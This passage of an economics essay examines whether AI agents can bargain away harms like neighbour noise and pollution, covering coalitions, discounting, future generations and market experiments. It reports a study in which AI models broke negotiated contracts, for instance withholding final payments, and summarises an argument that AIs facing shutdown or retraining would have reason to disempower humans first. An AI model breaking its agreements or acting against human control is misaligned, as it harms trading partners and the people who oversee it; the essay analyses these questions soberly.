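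Bargaining may also stay more expensive than Krier hopes. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts, but they also expect congestion and prices that are harder to compare. They leave the overall effect on welfare to future evidence. In a published discussion, *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild adds that large platforms could keep their market power by restricting which agents may communicate with one another.

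C's agent, for instance, would need some way to contact A through the booking site. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether an agent may act inside its user's account. Platforms can shut out useful agents if the decision is theirs, but if users decide, the companies that supply the agents may do too little to prevent harm to third parties, because they don't suffer all of that harm themselves. Zhang and Xu therefore propose requiring platforms to admit agents that meet certain standards, including security and auditability. This would help C if she had an account with the booking site. If she were only a neighbour, she would need a different right, one that obliged A to deal with a non-customer's agent.

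### Coalitions of residents

A single resident has little influence over a factory. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition almost instantly and naming a collective price for accepting more pollution. This would remove one of the obstacles Demsetz describes, the cost of getting together, which stops homeowners who might jointly be willing to pay a factory to reduce its smoke.

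The coalition would make the factory pay, but the price would still depend on how much money the residents have. Suppose that residents of a poor district would accept $50 each and residents of a rich one would want $5,000. The factory could pollute the poor district for $500,000 or the rich one for $50 million, so it would choose the poor one even if the smoke did the same damage to people's lungs. Krier himself observes that polluters find it easier to build in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons. His coalition would get the people in the favela some money, which is an improvement, but they would still breathe the smoke.

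Coalitions also face members who ask for too much. Suppose ten neighbours each have a right to quiet and each would lose only 0.2 points a week from the parties. They would lose 2 points in total and A and B would gain 4, so a deal could benefit everyone. But A and B need all ten to agree. Once nine have accepted 0.2 each, A and B have 2.2 points of their gain left, and the last neighbour can demand almost all of it. If several neighbours try this, no deal is possible.

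Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club as a solution. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that this gives homeowners a reason to be honest, because an inflated figure could prevent the deal and everyone receives the same price.

This may not work if everyone has to agree. Suppose three homeowners would accept 10, 20 and 60, and a developer would pay up to 120 in total. If every owner gets the same price, it has to be at least 60 each, or 180 in total, so the deal fails even though the owners need only 90 between them. If the club instead pays each owner the figure they entered, the deal can succeed, but each owner has a reason to inflate their figure. The club could let a majority bind the rest, but the owner who wanted 60 would then lose her right to refuse.

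Krier would also discourage inflated prices by charging persistent overbidders a percentage of what they ask. This could hurt people who ask for a lot because they suffer a lot. At a rate of 10 percent, C would pay 1 point a week to keep asking for 10, half of the 2 she has to spare. Another of his rules would make a group that blocks a project compensate the wider public for the public's losses. He has in mind homeowners who raise everybody else's rent by refusing to allow new housing. If a court extended the rule to lost bookings, C would have to pay for the quiet she supposedly owns.

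### Agent vouchers and equal votes

Krier acknowledges that rich people might have better agents. A commenter on the essay at Cosmos Institute worried that rich people could use those agents to cheat the payment system as well as to bargain. Krier proposes that governments or charities give poor people a basic agent, much as they provide public defenders in court. He compares these "agent vouchers" to Sweden's school vouchers. He would generously fund help with healthcare choices and democratic decisions, but not with disputes about garage parking.

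Such a voucher would give C a negotiator but no more money to negotiate with. Even a perfect agent can't buy quiet for 2 points from people who want at least 4. Krier also suggests giving everyone a basic allowance of computing credits or "agent wealth" to spend as they like. If C could use this allowance to pay A and B, an extra 3 points would be enough to make a deal. The allowance would then work as an income transfer, which agents can spend efficiently, but somebody else has to decide how large it should be.

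Krier would settle some questions by voting instead of payment. Agents would bargain with money over matters such as delivery routes, but each person would have an equal vote on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, so that a rich resident could not outbid a poor one on them.

A vote would help C only if enough voters were on her side. Suppose 20 households vote on the parties and three hear the noise. C may lose by 17 votes to 3, even if the other households hardly care about the result. Money lets people show how strongly they feel, but only up to what they can afford. Equal votes remove the advantage of wealth, but they give a sleepless neighbour no more influence than an indifferent one.

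Somebody also has to choose between payment and voting, and decide who can vote. Krier gives neighbourhood character as an example of a matter for equal votes, but in another example a developer pays homeowners to accept an ugly building. If A and B could choose the method, they would presumably prefer payment when C is poor and a vote when she is outnumbered.

### Krier's concessions

Krier agrees that agents can't settle who should hold a right to begin with, which he calls "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He concedes that wealth affects what people will accept, so a poor farmer who needs cash may sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory. People also tend to demand more for giving up a right than they would pay to acquire it, so whoever holds it first usually keeps it, even when bargaining is easy. He leaves open whether agents should correct this tendency. If C's agent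 decided that her price of 10 reflected this bias and reduced it to 3.5, A and B could pay her to give up her sleep.

He prefers to begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and to change them through democratic politics, with agents helping citizens deliberate. That may be a sensible starting point for noise and smoke, which courts have long dealt with. But A and B could be free to keep causing new kinds of harm until a legislature or court decides otherwise.

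Krier also accepts that the state has to enforce the bargains. If the trucking company refuses to pay the clean air fee, the family needs a court. He hopes that automated escrow accounts and reputation systems will settle most cases more cheaply, but both sides have to agree to put money in escrow. If A holds a party without asking C, C has no deal to enforce and needs a court to uphold her original right. Krier acknowledges that the rulers behind the courts may break promises too.

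Bargaining is unsuitable for some harms, even with good courts. Krier points out that someone planning to release a pathogen isn't looking for a deal, and that people can't reasonably put a price on a discovery that would let one person threaten civilisation. He wants the state to prohibit such actions. Accidents can cause a similar problem. If two agents trade a service that has a small chance of starting a pandemic, neither agent's owner could pay for the damage, so a promise of compensation would be nearly worthless.

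### Private information

Even when bargaining is free, people may fail to agree because they don't know what the other side would accept. Suppose A and B hold the right and know that C loses either 5 or 10 points a week, with equal probability. They need more than 4 points to stop. If they ask for just under 5, C will accept either way and they gain almost 1. If they ask for just under 10, she will accept only half the time, but they then gain almost 6, for an average of almost 3. So they ask for the higher price. If C's loss is 5, she refuses and the parties continue, although any price between 4 and 5 would have left all three better off.

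A mediator could solve this case by fixing the price at 4.5. But suppose A and B's gain from the parties might also be 8, and only they know whether it is 4 or 8. When the gain is 4 and C's loss is 5, the price has to be between 4 and 5. When the gain is 8 and her loss is 10, it has to be between 8 and 10, so no single price works for both cases. If the mediator asks each side for its figures, A and B have a reason to overstate their gain, and C has a reason to understate her loss.

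Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this difficulty is general when one buyer and one seller have independent private valuations. Unless an outsider adds money, no procedure can give both of them a reason to take part and be honest while ensuring that they trade exactly when a deal is worthwhile. Faster agents don't remove the problem, because it comes from people's reasons to hide what they know. An agent loyal to C would hide her loss of 10, since A and B would charge her nearly that much if they knew.

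Bargaining may still be valuable even though the theorem shows it can't be perfect. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, private information prevents at most half of the possible gains. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, assume that people want more of a good as they get richer, instead of valuing it independently of their wealth. They find that fully efficient trade is then possible if preferences don't depend too strongly on private information. A version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* also cites results showing that bargaining becomes almost efficient when there are many buyers and sellers. Those results don't help C much, because only A and B can sell her quiet in her own bedroom.

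Easy bargaining could even make the problem of private information worse. Another reader of Krier's essay pointed out that the effort people put into something can show how much they want it. At present, a neighbour who spends an evening writing to the council probably minds the noise. If agents make complaining effortless, A may receive demands from every flat in the street and find it hard to tell which neighbours are losing sleep.

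### Tests of agents' contracts

C would also need agents that can write good contracts and keep to them. Researchers have begun to test both abilities.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had six AI models play a board game called CT-Bench. In each game, two copies of the same model each try to reach a goal, using a chip of the right colour for every square. Each starts with chips mostly of one colour and may need the other's help. They can promise to use their own chips for each other's moves and later break the promise. On 40 of the 80 boards, one player can reach the goal alone while the other depends on help.

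The players earned on average 77 percent of the highest possible joint score without contracts, and 89 percent when they could agree on contracts that a computer program enforced. On the unequal boards, the weaker player's average score rose by 68 percent, while the stronger player's didn't change significantly. This supports the idea that enforceable agreements can help a weaker party.

But on boards where each player needed the other, contracts helped only when a program enforced them. Both players reached the goal in 79 percent of games with program-enforced contracts, 61 percent without contracts, and 46 percent with contracts in ordinary language, which another AI model interpreted during the game. Players with ordinary-language contracts seemed to rely on them too much and rejected further trades that they still needed.

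The weaker player in CT-Bench has chips to offer, so it is more like C with a legal right than C without one. Stronger players might also learn to demand more. In a version where players bargained over points, a take-it-or-leave-it approach on unequal boards was associated with an average net gain of 7.4 points for the stronger player. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may bargain differently.

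Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested three newer models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. In ContractSim, their test, a customer and a supplier negotiate a contract for regular deliveries, such as catering, and then carry it out over 11 weeks. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. About 85 percent of the contracts were expected to benefit both sides. In the rest, at least one side accepted a deal that was expected to leave it worse off. Uncertainty about prices and deliveries made the contracts worse. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that were good for both sides on average.

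The models were also unreliable at keeping contracts. When the researchers gave them ready-made contracts and partners that cooperated as long as they did, the models still broke the contract in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, typically because, as a customer, it withheld the final payment after receiving all the goods. When the researchers told the models not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rates fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but the models also earned less.

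These models were instructed to maximise their own gains, and the game had no courts or fines, so the high rates don't predict what agents would do under a working legal system. But the rates do suggest that C shouldn't pay A in advance for a quiet weekend. An escrow account could hold her money until Monday, if someone could reliably check whether a party took place.

Both tests involve only two players, with nobody outside the deal. Even a perfect score would not show whether agents respect the rights of a third person whom their contract harms.

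### Rights for AI systems

The proposals so far give rights to people whom trade may harm. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), instead propose giving rights to AI systems to keep people safe. They consider future AIs that act for themselves, on their own goals, unlike an agent such as A, which acts for an owner.

Salib and Goldstein argue that humans and such AIs would begin in a prisoner's dilemma. Humans could shut down or retrain an AI whose goals they disliked, so it would have a reason to disempower them first. Humans would expect this and have a reason to attack before it did, although both sides would prefer peace to a damaging conflict.

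They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little to change this. They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as companies can. An AI with these rights could sell its work and keep the proceeds. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, each benefiting both sides, and the prospect of further trade would make peace worth more than winning a conflict. A and B stay honest for the same reason when they value future weeks enough.

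If this worked, it would help even people who never trade with an AI, because they would benefit from peace without buying anything. An AI with property would also have something to lose in court. If the AI's noisy parties kept C awake, she could sue it and collect damages, provided the law gave her a right to quiet.

But the gains from trade give an AI a reason for peace only with people whose cooperation it values, or whose allies could harm it. The penniless man in the seaside town has nothing to sell it. If it bought up the housing there at market prices, it would break no contract with him, and its trading partners might welcome the sale. C could lose sleep because of a party that an AI and its human customers all wanted. As human labour becomes less useful, more people could end up in the penniless man's position, and the AI could have less reason for peace with humans in general. Future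 people cannot offer contracts, though others might hold rights in trust for them.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal could therefore reduce the danger of conflict while leaving most of the outsiders' problem unsolved. An AI's right to own a flat doesn't settle whether it may hold parties there. That depends on the neighbours' rights, so C still relies on whoever decides what those rights are.

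## Future people, who cannot bargain

C is alive now, so she could use or sell a right to quiet if a court gave her one. Someone who will be born in 2090 can't refuse a deal that two agents make this year, pay them to call it off, vote against it or take them to court. Krier's personal agents can't help that future person, who has no wants yet for an agent to learn. *The Value and Applicability of Coasian Bargaining in an Intergenerational Setting* (2011) models a bargain between people who live at different times, but the bargain needs a government to assign the rights, enforce them and act as go-between.

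### Owners who expect to sell

Markets do give some people alive today a selfish reason to look after things for later, because anyone who owns something that lasts has to think about what the next buyer will pay for it.

Suppose a landowner in the seaside town charges walkers to use her dunes and earns 6 a year. A developer offers her 100 for the land. If walkers will keep paying forever and the interest rate is 5 percent, the dunes are worth 6/0.05 = 120, because 120 in the bank would also earn 6 a year. So she turns the developer down. Even if she is eighty and doesn't care about posterity, she can sell the dunes for 120 to a younger owner, who will pay that much because he can later sell them to someone younger still. Through this chain of sales, the fees that walkers not yet born will pay help to save the dunes.

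But they don't help much, because income from 2090 onwards makes up only about 5 of the 120. If the walkers paid 4 a year, the land would be worth 80 and she would sell, even if people in 2090 would need the dunes badly but have little money. AI agents that forecast well might make such prices more accurate, but they would still be forecasting what people will pay.

Rising asset prices can also create support for environmental policy. *The Political Economy of Environmental Policy with Overlapping Generations* (Karp and Rezai, 2012) studies a tax that protects the environment in an economy where people trade a lasting asset. The asset's price reflects the future improvement, so its present owners, the older generation, gain from the tax. Future generations gain too. The young lose unless someone compensates them, because the tax lowers their real wages. Karp and Rezai conclude that the main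 conflict over such a policy is between the generations alive when a society adopts it. Some living people therefore have a selfish reason to want a policy that helps people born in 2090, though somebody still has to impose the tax.

This works only for things that someone owns. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so nobody can profit by keeping it clean and selling it to a younger buyer. Investors also have to look far enough ahead. Broome and Foley (2016), in *A World Climate Bank*, note that fifty years counts as long-term in bond markets, while climate change unfolds over 200 to 400 years. They argue that investors misjudge even the things they do own. The market value of fossil fuels reflects all known reserves, although burning more than a fraction of them would wreck the economy on which that value depends.

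### Discounting a harm a century away

To compare a future harm with a present gain, economists divide the harm by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years. The traders' δ does the same job, with δ equal to 1/(1 + r). Suppose a project is worth 100 now and will do 1,000 of harm in 100 years. At a rate of 5 percent, the harm counts as

1,000/1.05^100 ≈ 7.6,

and at 1 percent it counts as

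1,000/1.01^100 ≈ 370.

The project passes easily at 5 percent and fails badly at 1 percent. The dividing line is about 2.3 percent.

The rates in use differ even more widely. Broome and Foley report that the economist William Nordhaus took the risk-free market interest rate to be about 6 percent, while the Stern Review on climate change used a social discount rate of 1.25 percent. The same harm counts as about 3 at Nordhaus's rate and 289 at Stern's. Nordhaus's rate describes how people actually save, while Stern's describes how much weight the future should have.

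A sensible argument for the market rate is that the developer could fully compensate later people. If he puts 7.6 into a fund that earns 5 percent, it will grow to 1,000 in a century, and he will still be 92.4 ahead. But the project passes the test whether or not anyone sets up the fund. Even if he does, later people are fully compensated only if the fund earns 5 percent for a hundred years, nobody spends the money before then, and money can make up for the harm.

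A very low discount rate can hurt later people too. A government that discounts at 1 percent would approve a dam that returns 2 percent a year, even if other investments returned 5 percent. Over a century, 100 grows to about 724 at 2 percent and about 13,150 at 5 percent. In *Sustainability as Intergenerational Equity*, Norgaard (1991) argues for this reason that changing the discount rate is a poor way to protect the future. He thinks a society should first decide what it owes to later generations, then find the cheapest way to provide it.

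### Dividing a resource between generations

Norgaard's argument draws on *Intergenerational Resource Rights, Efficiency, and Social Optimality* (Howarth and Norgaard 1990), which examined how a society would use up a limited resource under different divisions of the rights to it. According to the summary in *Sustainability* (Norgaard 1992), each division of rights between generations leads to a different efficient path. If present people hold all the rights, it may be efficient for them to use nearly everything, but a different plan is efficient if later people hold half. Economists had been calling one of these paths "optimal" when it was only efficient for the existing division of rights.

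Howarth and Norgaard (1992), in *Intergenerational Transfers and the Social Discount Rate*, give a small model in which one can see this happen. It has three periods and two generations. The first generation lives in periods 1 and 2, and the second in periods 2 and 3. In each period, firms produce

output = (labour × capital × resource)^(1/3),

and a public agency sells them the resource from a fixed stock of 4 units per firm. The agency spreads its sales so that the price rises at the rate of interest. In period 2, the government makes each member of the first generation hand over an amount T to the second. Everyone saves and spends as suits them best. Solving the model's equations for two values of T gives the following results.

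| | T = 0 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First generation's consumption, young and old | 1.31 and 1.96 | 0.95 and 1.35 |
| Second generation's consumption, young and old | 0.32 and 0.52 | 0.94 and 1.28 |
| Resource left for period 3 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Interest rate, periods 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 | 50% and 65% | 43% and 37% |

The interest rates are high because each period is about half a lifetime. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient, but with no transfer the second generation consumes only about a quarter as much as the first. A transfer of 1 makes their consumption almost equal.

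The transfer also changes the discount rate. A harm of 100 in period 3 counts as about 40 in period 1 if T is 0, and about 51 if T is 1. So a society can't use the market rate to decide how much to leave to later people, because the rate depends on how much the society has already decided to leave.

The first generation would be better off without the transfer, so in the model a government has to enforce it. Howarth and Norgaard doubt that voluntary gifts would be enough. People who care about future generations in general, and not just their own grandchildren, face the same free-rider problem as the owners who could have fed the hungry household.

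Corrective charges don't settle the division either. Norgaard warns that charging for externalities without protecting the future can speed up the use of resources. For example, if a charge made a quarry quieter and cleaner, its neighbours might stop opposing it, and the owner could dig faster. He also mentions that driving a species to extinction is efficient under certain textbook conditions. If society decided that future people had a right to roughly today's diversity of species, extinction would rarely be efficient.

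### A trust fund for later generations

*Sustainability and the intergenerational distribution of natural resources entitlements* (Gerlagh and Keyzer, 2001) compares three policies for a resource that, much like the dunes, people can use up but also enjoy as it is. The first forbids all extraction. This prevents damage but may be wasteful, for instance if taking a little sand would pay for something every generation valued more. The second, called grandfathering, gives the whole resource to people alive now. The outcome is efficient, but each generation may be worse off than the one before.

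Under the third policy, a trust fund gives future generations claims to the resource. Roughly, present people have to pay for what they use up, and the fund keeps the later generations' share for them. Sand leaves the dunes only if it is worth more to the buyer than to the people who hold claims to it. Gerlagh and Keyzer find that only this policy both is efficient and protects the welfare of every generation.

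The result depends on trustees who keep the money for people who can't ask for it. Suppose the fund holds 1,000 and earns 5 percent a year. It lasts forever if the trustees pay out 50 a year, but runs out in about 37 years if they pay out 60. Everyone alive at the start gains from the higher payment, and the people who would object haven't been born yet. An AI agent could manage the account and might be harder to bribe than a person, but whoever can change its instructions will also be alive at the time.

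Governments and charities already run similar institutions. In *The ownership and funding of natural capital*, Helm (2019) uses trusts and sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's money, as models for a public fund that would pass on natural resources or their value to future generations.

### Paying for clean air with fewer roads

The trust fund and the transfer both require present people to give something up. Broome and Foley argue that controlling climate change needn't require a sacrifice from anyone. They imagine two islands. Factories on Windward Island cover Leeward Island in smog, and the wind is so strong that the Leeward Islanders can't send anything back. So they can't compensate the Windward Islanders for cutting the smog, just as later generations seem unable to compensate earlier ones. But if the Windward Islanders regularly float gifts downwind, they can cut the smog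 a little and keep a few of the gifts in return, which leaves both islands better off.

Present people also leave gifts to later people, such as roads, cities and unused natural resources. Suppose they are going to leave capital worth 100, along with climate damage of 40. The capital includes some roads that would be worth 20 to later people. If present people spent the money for those roads on wind farms instead, they could prevent 30 of the damage without reducing their own consumption. Later people would then get 80 − 10 = 70 instead of 100 − 40 = 60.

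In a market economy, nobody can order investors to make this switch. Broome and Foley therefore propose a World Climate Bank that would sell very long-term bonds. Investors who bought the bonds would have less money for roads and ships, and the bank would spend what it borrowed on green investment. It would also compensate people who lose from the change, including consumers facing higher energy prices and the owners of coal and oil. Interest on the bonds would come from carbon taxes or a share of national revenues.

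The bank might have to keep its promises for 300 years. Broome and Foley worry that countries could withdraw and leave it short of money, so they would make membership a condition of belonging to bodies such as the World Trade Organization. That protects the bondholders, but later people would still be at risk because the bank might spend the loans on present consumption. They would then inherit capital of 80 and the full damage of 40, leaving them with 40, which is less than they would have had if nobody had tried to help them.

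The plan also assumes that present people intend to leave something to later generations. If they left roads only because they wanted to drive on them, they would gain nothing by building fewer. Broome and Foley think the assumption probably holds, because most wealthy people leave money to their heirs, but they also offer an alternative that uses pensions. Suppose emissions by people born around 1970 harm only people born around 2090. These two groups never meet, but people born around 2030 will overlap with both. This middle group could pay the older group larger pensions in return for lower emissions, and later collect larger pensions from the younger group. They would have to trust people who aren't yet born to pay them back, and they would have little reason to check that emissions had fallen, since the harm would never reach them.

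Broome and Foley admit that their plan is unfair. If someone harms you every day until you pay him to stop, the deal leaves you both better off, but he has still wronged you. They also accept that the best policy would require some sacrifice from present people. They settle for less because climate negotiators have refused such a sacrifice for so long.

Arrhenius, in a response also titled *A World Climate Bank*, asks why rich governments couldn't themselves buy out the fossil fuel owners. A government can threaten to nationalise a company or pass a law against it, which should bring the price down.

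### Who the future people will be

Arrhenius also points out that the usual idea of efficiency applies only when the same people exist in every outcome. Here they don't, because the choice of policy affects who will be born.

The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had conceived a month later, a different child would have been born. A decision to build on the dunes changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, the people in the town will probably all be different from those who would otherwise have lived there.

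Suppose a girl is born in the town in 2090, after the dunes have gone, and is glad to be alive. If the town had kept the dunes, she would never have existed, so it is hard to say the construction made her worse off, or to work out what would compensate her. The same problem affects the figures for roads and wind farms. The later people who get 70 may not be the ones who would have got 60, so perhaps no particular person has gained.

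One answer is to give rights to whoever is alive at the time. A trust can name "the residents of the town in 2090" as its beneficiaries before anyone knows who they will be. But the girl might say she would gladly have waived her right to the dunes, since she owes her life to their destruction.

Another answer is that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for no particular person. If a town could have either a thousand people who live well or a thousand different people who live badly, the first outcome seems plainly better. Parfit accepted a principle of this kind. It supports a duty to protect the dunes because doing so brings about the better outcome, but it does not give the girl a right to that protection. Cases are much harder when the number of people also differs.

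The problem doesn't arise for some of the people who will be alive in 2090. A child born this year will be about 64 by then, and she can be worse off, in the ordinary sense, without the dunes.

### A game in which nobody can pay back

Meeting any obligation to future people requires somebody to give something up and get nothing in return. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, tested whether people would do this. They recruited Americans online and paid each 50 cents, plus a bonus of up to a dollar depending on how a game went.

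Five people formed a generation and shared a pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next five people. If they took more, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 percent chance of another, so a game lasted five generations on average. If every generation stopped at 50, they would take an average of 250 units in total, compared with 100 if the first took everything. But players who cared only about their own earnings would take 20 each, because no later player could reward them for taking less.

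When everyone chose freely, 68 percent of players took 10 units or fewer, but the pools collapsed anyway. Of the 18 games that reached a second generation, only 4 still had a full pool. By the third generation there were 2, and by the fourth there were none.

In another 20 games, each player proposed an amount and all five had to take the median proposal. All 20 pools survived to the end. With voting, three moderate players are enough to preserve the pool, whereas free choice usually requires all five to be moderate. If 68 percent of people take exactly 10 and the rest take 20, a random group of five is entirely moderate about 15 percent of the time, but has a moderate majority about 81 percent of the time. Voting also seemed to make players more generous, as 88 percent now proposed 10 or less. Hauser and colleagues think this is because some people will hold back only if they know that others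 will too.

Voting still worked fairly well when the researchers made restraint less attractive. A pool's chance of survival fell by about 5 percentage points for each 10-point cut in the chance of another generation, and by about 15 points for each 10-unit cut in the amount a generation could safely take.

In these games, taking 10 units instead of 20 cost a player only about 50 cents, and people may vote differently on a tax that costs them hundreds of dollars a year. About half the players passed two quizzes about the rules, and the researchers counted only those players. They also compared 128 countries and found that the more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies, even after allowing for income, inequality and corruption, but this correlation can't show that democracy was the cause.

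A vote also has to bind everyone. In another 20 games, three players had to follow the median of their own proposals while the other two took whatever they liked, and far fewer pools survived. The researchers then simulated 10,000 pools over 15 generations, based on the players' decisions. When the vote bound all five players, 84 percent of the pools lasted, compared with 1.5 percent when it bound only three. A town that voted to protect its dunes could have the same problem if the rule covered local landowners but not agents buying land for people elsewhere.

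## What experiments show about trade at a third party's expense

The example of A, B and C assumes that the agents ignore C's lost sleep, but real traders may be kinder. Most players in the game about future generations held back for strangers who could never repay them, and traders might also hold back when a deal would hurt somebody outside it.

Economists have run several experiments in which people make deals that harm a third party who can't respond. In most of the AI experiments below, the victims are instead customers, competitors or the agents' own users.

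### The life of a mouse

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, had people choose between receiving money and saving a laboratory mouse's life. The mice were surplus animals that would otherwise have died, and the researchers bought and cared for the ones that participants saved. A mouse is an outsider in the strictest sense because it can't pay, complain or retaliate.

In an experiment by Falk and Szech, some participants decided alone whether to take 10 euros and let a mouse die, and 45.9 percent took the money. Others bargained in pairs over how to split 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72.2 percent of the sellers in these pairs were willing to accept 10 euros or less. *Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020) cites a figure of 75.9 percent, presumably from a version with more buyers and sellers. Falk and Szech concluded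 that markets make people more willing to harm third parties.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same data. They counted the mice that died instead of the people willing to let one die. By that count the market hardly mattered, because 47.7 percent of the mice died in the two-person market and 45.9 percent died when people decided alone.

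Falk and Szech answered that a deal needs two willing people, so if the market had no effect on anyone's morals, only about 0.459 × 0.459 = 21.1 percent of the mice should have died. Breyer and Weimann replied that this calculation leaves out many possible deals. Someone who would accept 4 euros can make a deal with someone who wants 15, even though the second person would have refused 10. Breyer and Weimann's arithmetic is right, but the mouse was still no safer in the market, where either of two people could save it instead of only one.

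Breyer and Weimann also doubt that the bargaining was a typical market. A shopper choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate sees two fixed prices and decides without haggling, much like the participants who decided alone. On this view, people showed more concern for the mouse in the setting that most resembled a shop. That argument may hold for supermarkets, but AI agents could make haggling easy enough to be normal, and then the two-person version would be the better comparison.

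Their most damaging objection is that the market differed from the solo decision in several ways at once. Participants in the market had a partner, bargained over the price and played ten rounds instead of one. Any of these differences could have made them more willing to let the mouse die.

### One round or ten

In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the effect of the market from that of repetition. They offered students in Zurich up to 20 Swiss francs, but taking the money cancelled a 60-franc donation that would have paid for a leprosy patient's operation in India.

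In the market version, two students had three minutes to agree on how to split the 20 francs. In the other version, one student decided for both by marking whether to accept each possible split in whole francs. Some groups did this once, and others did it ten times, with a random draw to decide which round counted. The table gives the share of students willing to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less.

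| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One student decides for both | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two students bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But playing ten rounds had a large effect, and the market made no significant difference when the number of rounds was the same.

Part of the increase comes from the method of counting. The ten-round figures include anyone who accepted a low price even once, and students had ten chances to do so. If each student's median price counts instead, the figures fall to 57.1 percent without the market and 56.6 percent with it, still well above 41 percent. Among the students who decided for both, about four in ten named the same price every time, and they were no more willing to take the money than students who played once. The rest varied their price, and Bartling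 and colleagues suggest that people who turn down the money in one round may feel entitled to take it in another, which psychologists call moral licensing.

Students in the market got a new partner each round, so nobody could reward or punish a partner later. The result therefore doesn't show that repetition harms outsiders by building trust between traders, and the experiment doesn't test the patience that keeps A and B's arrangement going.

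The experiment does show that many traders care about an outsider. In the one-round market, 44 percent of students neither made nor accepted any offer, even though they might have got most of the 20 francs. In the ten-round market, 15 percent refused in every round. They gained nothing by refusing, and their partners lost money, so the restraint must have come from their own consciences or from the wish to look decent to the researchers. In a separate group of students, 61 of 62 expected the others to call taking the money socially inappropriate.

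In both experiments, participants who gave up money were rescuing a victim from harm they had not caused, since the mouse would have died anyway and the patient already had leprosy. People may be more reluctant to cause new harm, such as keeping a neighbour awake. On the other hand, the researchers told participants exactly what their choice would do to the victim, and traders in ordinary markets seldom get such a clear warning.

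### Traders who expect somebody else to make the deal

A student in Zurich who refused a deal saved the donation, but refusing may not prevent harm in a large market, because a competitor can make the same deal moments later. Ziegler and colleagues tested how knowing this affects people's restraint.

In an Amsterdam experiment, each market had five buyers and five sellers. Every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF, which would have bought four doses of measles vaccine, enough for two people. The early trades earned the buyer and seller €3.80 or €2.40 between them, more than UNICEF lost. Later trades earned them only 60, 40 and then 20 cents.

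In one version, each person could make one trade, so the market allowed at most five trades. In another, each person could make three, and the maximum was fifteen. In both, a buyer or seller who held back could reduce the total. The last version also allowed up to fifteen trades but set no personal limit, so one buyer and one seller could make all of them, and anyone who held back could expect someone else to trade instead.

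Ziegler and colleagues compared the number of trades with the number that entirely selfish people would make. Trade reached 75.5 percent of that level with a limit of one, 78.3 percent with a limit of three, and 99 percent with no limit. The last nine of the fifteen trades earned the traders €3.60 in total and cost UNICEF €13.50. When only 20 cents remained to be gained from a trade, 83 percent of people in the unlimited market still tried to make one, compared with 16 percent and 32 percent in the other two markets.

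To test whether a few callous people made most of the trades in the unlimited market, the researchers formed groups of people who had all shown about average concern for the donations when deciding alone. These groups traded just as selfishly. In further sessions, participants were more likely to trade when they expected more of the others to do so. That is only a correlation, but together with the effect of removing the limit, it is strong evidence that people were thinking "if I don't, someone else will".

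Participants in all three markets rated taking €1 to cancel a donation as roughly "somewhat socially inappropriate". Those in the unlimited market were no more lenient than the rest, but they stopped acting on that judgment. In an earlier experiment by Bartling and Özdemir, which Ziegler and colleagues cite, people didn't use this excuse when a social norm condemned the selfish choice. The norm in the Amsterdam experiment seems to have been too weak to prevent its use.

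The Amsterdam results also partly contradict the ones from Zurich. Ziegler and colleagues had another group decide alone over the same number of rounds, and 59.3 percent cancelled a donation to UNICEF for €1.50 or less at least once. In the market with a limit of one trade, 89 percent did. So even with the same number of rounds, the market made people more selfish, or at least more likely to cancel a donation.

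One possible reason is that the solo deciders in Amsterdam had no partner. In Zurich, the student who decided for both also earned money for the other person, whereas in Amsterdam only people in the market could benefit someone else by trading. If this explains the difference, people made some of the extra trades out of consideration for their trading partner. That would fit the worry that A and B could be generous to each other and still keep C awake, but the experiments weren't designed to test it.

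People also cared somewhat less about the donations after trading. When they decided alone again at the end, people from both markets with fifteen trades wanted about 20 cents less than before to cancel a donation. Among people who had decided alone throughout, the amount fell by 6.5 cents.

If AI agents reason in the same way, a crowded market would be bad for C. A landlord's agent that turns down a party can expect the guests to book another flat in the building. Each agent could correctly predict that its own refusal would not help C, although C would sleep if they all refused.

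### AI sellers and their customers

Much of the research on AI agents in markets is about whether sellers will collude, meaning keep prices high together. Collusion harms the sellers' customers, not people outside the market.

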